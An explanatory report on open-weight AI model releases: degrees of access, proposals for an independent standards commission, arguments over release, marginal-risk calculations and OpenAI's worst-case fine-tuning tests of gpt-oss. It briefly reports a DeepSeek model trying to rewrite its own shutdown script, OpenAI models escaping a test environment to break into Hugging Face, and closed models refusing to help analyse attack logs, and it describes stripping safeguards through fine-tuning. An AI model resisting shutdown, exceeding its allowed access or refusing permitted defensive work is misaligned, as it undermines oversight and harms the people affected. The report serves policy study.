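# Open-weight AI model releases and proposals for an independent body to set their safety standards

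## What an open-weight release is and who decides on it

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to what a user types. After training a model, a developer can publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. It can instead keep them on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Models offered this way, such as Anthropic's Claude models, are called closed.

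The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the model's weights makes it available to universities, small companies and people working in languages that the big developers neglect. It also makes the model available to criminals, and the developer cannot take it back. Today the developer usually decides alone whether to publish the weights. Several proposals would move some of that decision to an independent commission, a body outside the developers that writes safety standards for releases, reviews releases, or does both.

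### What a person with the weights can do

A customer of a closed service sends a request to the developer's computers and receives an answer. The developer can filter and log both, and can close the customer's account. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't see the requests or answers. A hospital may want to run a model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and a fraudster may want to avoid the developer's oversight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that when people run the model themselves, the developer can't spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use back to its source.

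The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and people use it to adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language.

Fine-tuning is also a common way to remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs on the developer's servers, and these are not released with the weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters running. Other safeguards are built into the weights, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. These are included in the download, but anyone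 who has the weights can remove them with further training. For this reason, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the American developer Thinking Machines explains how it released its Inkling models, rejects refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

Weights are a file that the holder can copy and pass on. Most users could not remove a safeguard themselves, but Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can do it once and publish the altered version for everyone else to download.

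In practice, people can use open weights only if they have access to machines that can run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish making a component available from giving people the means to use it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised equipment. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. That is probably right where the misuse requires fine-tuning, but it is less reassuring about misuse that only requires running the model, since people can rent the machines and one well-funded group can host an altered model for many others.

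### Why nobody can recall a release

Once people have downloaded the weights, there is no way to delete every copy. Sites that host code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. But this does not stop anyone who kept a copy or finds one elsewhere.

Flaws are also harder to fix in an open-weight model. A company that discovers a flaw in a closed model fixes it on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason to stay with it.

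A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back. Waiting keeps both options open, though it delays any benefits of release. Released weights remain available permanently, but the danger they pose can fall if defenders patch the systems the model could attack, or rise if someone finds a way to make the model more capable through further training.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open-source"

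People often call these models "open-source", but the term is usually inaccurate. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that permits nearly any use, change and redistribution. Most open-weight releases leave out the training code and training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. Some also carry restrictive licences. Meta, for example, published code for running its Llama models but not for training them, and it attached conditions to their use. According to *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), models also differ from other software in a way that no licence could change. Programmers can fully analyse a program's behaviour from its code, but nobody can yet do this with a model, even one that comes with extensive documentation.

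People who care about transparency object mainly to the missing data and code, but these omissions hardly matter to those worried about misuse, because the weights are enough to run and change the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the latter argument in *Beyond the Binary*, and they doubt that licences do much to prevent misuse. They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

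### Degrees of access

Between a chatbot on a website and a model published with everything that went into it lie several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have reworked the list in various ways. For decisions about safety, these are the steps that matter most:

| Degree of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Partial release? |
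| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored service | Send requests and read answers | Filters, logs, updates, accounts, shutdown | No, ordinary use |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data, on the provider's servers | The same, with a weaker hold on how the retrained model behaves | Yes |
| Weights for vetted users | Study and alter the model's internals | Who gets access and on what terms | Yes |
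| Weights under a restrictive licence | Download, run and alter the model; some uses breach the terms | A legal claim against violators it can find | Yes |
| Freely licensed weights | The same, with hardly any conditions | Nothing that affects copies already out | Yes |
| Weights with data and code, unrestricted | Also inspect and attempt to repeat the training | Nothing that affects copies already out | No, full release |

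A partial release gives outsiders more than ordinary use of a service but less than unrestricted weights, data and code. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined "partially open" models more narrowly, as those released with some combination of weights, code and data under licences or access controls. That definition would exclude hosted fine-tuning.

The label "partial" is a poor guide to risk, because partial releases fall on both sides of the point where a developer loses control of its model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places that point where the weights become publicly downloadable. Until then, a developer can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down, but afterwards it can do none of these. Hosted fine-tuning and a Llama download both count as partial releases, yet a developer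 facing a wave of misuse could quickly switch off the fine-tuning service and could do nothing about the downloads.

Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, says that such services offer most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor use and cut people off. There are two reasons to discount this claim a little. First, Tse and colleagues observe that customers can also override a model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service, so the provider's control depends on how closely it monitors them. Second, some research requires access to the weights. Thinking Machines itself credits researchers who could study open weights directly with discovering how shallow refusal training is.

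A developer can give vetted users access to weights in two ways. If the users work on the developer's machines, the developer can end their access. If they download a copy, the developer knows who has it and can hold them to a contract, but it relies on every recipient's honesty and computer security. A single leaked copy can make the weights public even though nobody decided to release them.

The scale is also a simplification, since a release's licence and contents can vary separately. The BLOOM model came with weights, data and code but with restrictions on use, so its contents are more open than those of DeepSeek's R1 but its licence is less so. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that benefits and risks depend on which components a developer publishes.

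Staged release was one of Solaiman's six levels, but it is better thought of as a way of moving between levels, in which the developer uses the evidence to decide whether to take each step. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model this way. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through a programming interface, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can stop a staged release at any step before publishing the weights.

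### Who decides, and what a commission could take over

Bateman and colleagues, including people from AI companies, universities and civil society, wrote in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms internally and largely in private. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews three well-known schemes for graded access, between fully closed and fully open release, and finds that each also leaves the choice to the developer. Özcan and colleagues stress that one company can therefore freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.

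Companies have begun to set formal rules for these decisions, which they still make themselves. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a committee must approve any model that matches or beats the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area before its weights are released. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need.

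Who decides on a release would matter even if everyone agreed on the facts. Bateman and colleagues describe release decisions as value judgments, because the evidence is always incomplete and the outcome depends on how much risk and uncertainty the decision-maker will tolerate. A company that profits from a release and a public body that is accountable for any damage could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same test results.

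An independent commission could do any of three jobs, and it is easy to run them together.

An independent body could write release standards, or rules on what a developer must show before it publishes a model's weights. Thinking Machines says its own account is not a complete release standard, which would have to settle what evidence justifies moving from one stage of access to the next, how to treat uncertainty, which changes should halt the process, and how to measure whether the outside world is ready. Tse and colleagues offer part of such a standard, though developers are free to ignore it. They define three zones: full release where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, restricted or staged release where it is tolerable only with extra measures, and no release where the model crosses a red line.

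An independent body could test models, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their joint evaluation found that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The evaluation came out a week after Moonshot released the model, and neither institute could have stopped the release even if the result had been alarming. The White House's pre-release review is voluntary and, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports, does not restrict open models after their release.

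An independent body could instead have the power to permit or forbid releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint that would give CAISI this power, treats who runs the assessments as a separate choice. Private assessors could run them, or the government could, perhaps faster and more independently while there are only about five frontier developers. The institute also warns that the system would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

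A body can do one of these jobs without the others, but its effect then depends on who does the rest. If nobody outside the company tests its models, the developer certifies its own compliance with the standard. If nobody has written a standard, testers can score a model but have no agreed threshold for deciding whether the score is too high. Özcan and colleagues put evaluators and standard-setters in one group and the governments that enforce in another. A government can also have the power to forbid without a release standard. The US Commerce Department, for example, can place a foreign company on its Entity List, which effectively cuts off the company's access to American technology without a licence, though this would not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing weights.

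These questions became pressing in the summer of 2026. By then most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and Hedlin cites a UK AISI estimate from July that the leading ones trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Talk of banning Chinese models revived in Washington after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials wary of regulation had blocked several earlier attempts, including an Entity List plan. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) noted that month that Beijing was reportedly weighing export restrictions of its own. Anthropic and Nvidia publicly opposed blanket bans. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) records that by mid-October the United States had put no Chinese open-weight developer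 on the Entity List over distillation, the alleged copying of American models through their outputs. In November officials were considering a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose which Chinese models they use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Several plans for a new federal regulator of frontier AI were also before Congress.

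## Arguments for and against releasing weights

Much of the American technology industry opposed a ban on Chinese models when officials in Washington discussed one in July 2026. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

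The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers control, let outsiders inspect models, and help defend against cyberattacks. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory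 safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

The two positions are closer than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepts the letter's points about access and customer control, and its point about competition for at least some uses. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and OpenAI signed the letter only days later. A company can oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still want limits on the most dangerous ones.

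Mandatory tests could still be harder for open models to pass. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters on its own servers and try again. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such filters, because users don't have to run them. A test that models must pass before release would therefore block some open models that would have passed as closed ones.

Both camps also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. The Next Web reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model startup 01.AI, found the missing signature more interesting than the others. These financial interests are a reason to check each side's premises, but they don't show which are false.

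### The case for release

A developer that publishes a model's weights spares others the high cost of training it, since copying the weights costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million in early 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more. The signatories add that an organisation can run a small specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems.

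One objection is that a closed service may be better value. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback and logs that help closed developers improve their products, and that heavy customisation makes economies of scale harder. The reply is that some users, such as speakers of languages the big developers neglect, may have no good closed service to buy.

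The access argument is strongest for models well below the frontier, since most organisations would use those for everyday tasks. A rule that covered only the most capable models would preserve most of this benefit, at least at first. But capabilities that are exceptional today will be common in a few years, so a threshold fixed at today's frontier would eventually cover ordinary models too.

One argument for releasing weights is that it increases competition, because many companies can host and adapt the same model and no single provider can set the price. Kapoor and colleagues expect more competition among the businesses that build on models, but doubt that releasing weights does much to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers.

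The signatories also claim that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues share the worry that many applications depending on one model could fail together, and they expect customised open models to behave more diversely. Tse and colleagues warn that open models can create the same problem when a large share of applications is built on a few of them, because a flaw in a base model spreads to every application that uses it. The risk probably depends more on how many base models are in wide use than on whether they are open.

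Customers want control partly because a provider can change or withdraw a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier work. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses for which open models remain important. There is also a political argument that people who hold the weights can set their own rules about acceptable behaviour, instead of leaving the developer to decide alone.

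However, people who can change a model's behaviour can also remove its refusals. The signatories prefer "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" to restrictions imposed in advance. That policy is reasonable for fraud, where society can observe the harm and respond, but poor for a biological attack, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

Some research on how models work and how to make them safe requires access to the weights. Safety filters on closed models can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* extends the argument to the risk of losing control of AI. It argues that, at current capability levels, open weights both let people outside the companies do safety research and make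 the public more aware of what AI can do. The post concedes that open weights may also help outsiders advance AI capabilities, which it considers probably harmful on balance.

The signatories compare this to open-source software, where many programmers can find and repair a flaw. The comparison only partly works, because weights are far harder to analyse than code and researchers can't trace a bias to its source without the training data. A developer could also give vetted researchers access without publishing anything, but it would then choose who examines its model and might exclude critics it dislikes.

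### A law requiring open weights

Jake Gold, a software engineer, would go much further than the signatories. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes that any model offered to the public must have open weights from the day of its release. Companies could keep internal and research models private, and governments could still have access to those.

Gold was responding to Amodei's call in September for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. He argues that the leading companies would help write the rules, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. He expects each incident to add a rule and no rule to be removed, until only large companies could afford to comply. He says companies would have no way to game a requirement to publish their weights. He also thinks this requirement would slow frontier development, presumably because a company that must give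 away its product has less money and less reason to train the next one.

The exemption for internal models is the weak point, because a company with a very capable model could decline to offer it to the public and use it privately to do research, write software or trade. The public would lose access, and the company would keep an advantage that no competitor could copy. The meaning of "offers to the public" would also be open to dispute if a company sold access only to selected business customers. Gold could reply that a company which can't sell its best model to the public would earn less from it, so the law would still slow the company down. But the proposal doesn't solve the problem of a public model that is dangerous if misused, since the law would require the company to hand it over.

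His complaint about who writes the rules doesn't depend on his remedy. Any commission that needs technical staff will find most candidates in the companies it reviews.

### The case against release

The first argument against release is that if anyone can remove a model's safeguards, its developer has to assume that criminals will use it without them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened safeguards by accident.

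Defenders of release answer that closed models' safeguards fail too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users have broken through the safeguards on closed services, including by fine-tuning. Open models should therefore be compared with closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail, though these failures don't establish how large the difference in safety is. Developers may also find better ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and Amodei himself calls some recent work on this promising.

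The developer also gives up monitoring, so it cannot shut down an account that is scanning hundreds of companies for weaknesses. A closed provider can also label the images and text its model generates, but Tse and colleagues explain that someone running a model locally can leave the labels out or remove them from the model.

Kapoor and colleagues reasonably question how much monitoring achieves. A security team and an attacker may ask a model to find flaws in the same software, and the provider can't easily tell them apart from the request. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that companies hosting open models could do some monitoring. Still, a provider that sees an account's whole history has more evidence than one that sees a single request, and neither can see what happens on a private machine.

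The third argument is that nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake is permanent. Supporters of release see an advantage in the same fact, because no company or government can later take a useful model away from a hospital or a university. The signatories add that outsiders can breach closed models too. But a developer can try to prevent a theft. When the possible damage is much larger than the benefit of having the model a little sooner, there is value in waiting for more information before an irreversible release.

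Finally, publishing a model gives it to attackers along with everyone else. Mishcon de Reya responds that restrictions will not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. That seems right about well-funded states. It applies less to a small criminal group that could download a model but could never train or steal one. The strength of this argument against release depends on who gains more from a widely available model, and on what attackers could already do without it.

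### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The signatories and Amodei disagree most clearly about whether broad access to advanced AI helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find weaknesses and respond. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more, and he wants testing to settle the question.

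Both sides could cite an incident from that month. Closed OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). According to Axios, commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. However, a closed provider could have helped just as well if it had given verified security teams a less restricted service. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models without heavy refusals, but weaker evidence that everyone needs them.

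*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives the fullest argument that defenders have the advantage. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so they have less to gain from AI. As of 1 July, Saxe saw AI mostly improving existing tactics and no sudden crisis.

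Saxe also says that the outcome depends on who adopts the tools and how fast, which is a weak point in the argument. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Organisations with outdated software and exposed administrator pages will probably be slow to adopt AI defences. If expert attackers gain little, inexpert attackers, who are far more numerous, may gain the most.

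Amodei's main example comes from biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, because people would have to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines. Giving defenders more copies of the model would speed up some of the research but not manufacturing or distribution. Whether a model could give an attacker such help is an empirical question, so he wants models tested before release.

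Events in cybersecurity have since made the optimistic view less certain. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but they grant that defenders can use the model too.

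More than a month after Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He cites work in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited it. He points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to the page, so finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

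The vulnerability disclosures are hard to interpret. Defenders are often the first to find the vulnerabilities that get published, so a sharp rise could mean that attackers are gaining an advantage, that defenders are clearing a backlog, or both. Data on successful intrusions and on how long organisations take to install fixes would be more informative.

Project Glasswing suggests a way to give defenders some of the advantage without settling whether weights should be released. If defenders get a capable model several months before everyone else, they can fix many flaws before attackers can use it to look for them. But somebody has to choose the early users, and volunteers who maintain a small but important program may be left out. Early access also does little against threats such as biological weapons, where there is nothing to patch.

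### The marginal-risk framework

An attacker who could already do something with a search engine gains little when a new model can help with it. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this point. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models or with technology that already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the open release − risk without it

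The second term is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. If an open model tells a user accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen, that looks alarming compared with having no information on the subject, but it adds almost nothing when a web search returns the same facts.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps and work through two examples. The entries below describe the position in early 2024.

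| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Name the threat, the likely offenders and their resources | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Establish the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools, and one flaw is enough | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 images of women |
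| 3. List the existing defences | Layered security, payments to people who report flaws, defenders' own searches | Websites take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Fine-tuned models let non-experts depict specific people, and there are real victims |
| 5. Judge how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
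| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released stay in use whatever happens later |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The examples show why a single verdict on "open models" is not much use. Nobody can withdraw released weights, which matters a great deal for abusive images but mattered much less for software flaws in 2024.

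Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models increase the risk.

The software column is out of date. Step 4 relied on there being no known cases, and step 6 assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. A downloadable model can now build a complete attack, so an assessor would have to redo both steps. This is more a reason to put an expiry date on the method's results than a fault in the method.

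Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their framework. It covers only known kinds of risk. It also gives no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release one.

### The moving baseline

Many developers assess marginal risk, often using other companies' models as the baseline. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave extra weight to the harm gpt-oss would add beyond that of existing technology. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published company safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

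When a standard compares new models with existing open ones, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose it permits any model that exceeds the strongest existing open model by no more than 5% on some measure of dangerous capability. If that existing model scores 100, the first release can score 105 and the second 110.25. After ten releases, the score could reach 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, even though every release met the standard.

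Tightening the limit to 1% doesn't solve this, because developers could take fifty smaller steps and reach about 164. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the same point, adding that several developers taking small steps at once multiply the overall rate of increase. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also warns that small additions, repeated indefinitely, could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparison with a developer's own previous open-weight releases as a condition for publishing a new one.

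A reader's comment on the newsletter post shows how marginal risk can be small even when total risk is large. In the example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is a 10% chance that the first such AI turns out to be safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. The third developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to an unacceptable risk. The numbers are deliberately extreme and concern building AI rather than publishing weights, but the same arithmetic applies whenever several actors could each cause the same harm.

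A serious argument for release is that if attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another may protect nobody, while the public loses its benefits. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, is the right measure of what one developer's decision will change.

According to Williams and colleagues, a new release adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A famous company's release might reach people who had never heard of an obscure existing model. The argument that a release adds no risk fails more clearly for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because harm grows with the number of users.

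So a developer and a commission have reason to use different baselines. A developer deciding on one model needs to know what that model adds today, while a commission writing a rule for everyone also has to consider where a long series of permitted releases will lead. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If the 5% limit were measured from a fixed level of 100, the second release in the example would fail, because its level of 110.25 is above 105.

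A fixed limit has drawbacks too. Once a developer outside the commission's reach publishes a model above the limit, the rule still restricts everyone who obeys it but no longer keeps the capability out of circulation. The limit may also become too strict if defences improve, since a level of 163 could be safer once systems are well patched than 100 is now. A sensible standard would need both comparisons, and a commission would have to revise the fixed limit openly when it had evidence that society could withstand more.

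### What a two-month delay is worth

The arguments about recall, benefits and rival releases all matter when deciding whether to publish weights now or spend two months testing first. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on.

Suppose a model would give the public 10 units of benefit a month but has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Two months of testing would catch 80% of such dangers, and the developer would then fix the problem or withhold the model. The public would lose 2 × 10 = 20 units of benefit during the delay, but testing would reduce the expected loss from danger by 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 40 units. Testing first is therefore better by 20 units.

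If there is a 50% chance that another developer will publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the delay prevents nothing half of the time, so the expected saving falls to 20 and the developer only breaks even. If the chance of serious danger is 2% instead of 5%, the delay loses more than it saves even if no other developer would publish such a model.

| Chance of serious danger | Chance of an equal model from a rival | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
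| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| 5% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2% | 0% | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 2% | 50% | 20 | 8 | −12 |

Without a rival, testing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20 ÷ (1,000 × 0.8), or 2.5%. With the rival, the threshold is 5%. Two experts who put the danger at 2% and 5% would probably think they closely agreed, yet they would give opposite advice in the case without a rival. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the worst case were 10,000 units, the threshold without a rival would fall to 0.25%.

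The rival's effect depends on when it releases its model. In the table, the public loses the full 20 units of benefit even when another developer publishes, which fits a rival that releases at the end of the two months. If the rival releases on the first day, people can use its model in the meantime and lose little from the delay. If there is a 50% chance of a first-day release, the expected loss from delay falls to 10 while the saving stays at 20, so testing is worthwhile again. Developers who cite competitors as a reason not to wait tend to count the harm that rivals would cause anyway but overlook the benefit that rivals would also provide.

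Faster testing can also change whether delaying a release is worthwhile. With a 2% chance of danger and no rival, the 10 units lost to a one-month test are worth losing if the test catches more than half of the dangers. A rule requiring developers to wait would also reduce the chance of a rival release during the delay, provided it applied to the rivals too.

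## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

The delay calculation assumed that two months of testing would catch 80% of serious dangers. Nobody knows the real figure, and it depends partly on which version of a model the testers examine. Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently a new model refuses harmful requests, but those rates describe the model as released, and a determined attacker will alter it. In worst-case testing, the testers remove the safeguards by further training and then measure what the model can do.

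### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has machine-learning skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

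They trained the model further to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. They also used further training to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a danger level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so it used o3 for comparison.

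For the biology tests, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. They then tested it on four sets of questions.

| Test | What it asks | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
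| ProtocolQA | What went wrong in a published lab protocol | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | What went wrong in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final model rather than a near-final version, puts o3 ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests and found that the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

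OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main open comparison, but while the work was under way, Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which proved competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI had found that gpt-oss added something to the open models available in early summer, but after these releases it found that gpt-oss added little.

The comparison also favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models and ran most of them without a browser. They could probably have scored higher. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk, since the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. But it also means OpenAI never measured how dangerous the existing open models could become.

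For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden string of text. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. The extra training seemed to help slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. They also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where a complete attack requires several linked steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided.

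OpenAI said the model did poorly at hacking because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. It never refused, so removing refusals gained nothing, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its main limitation was a lack of general competence at long tasks, which is the sort of weakness developers work hardest to fix. GLM-5.3, a later model that anyone can download, can build complete attacks.

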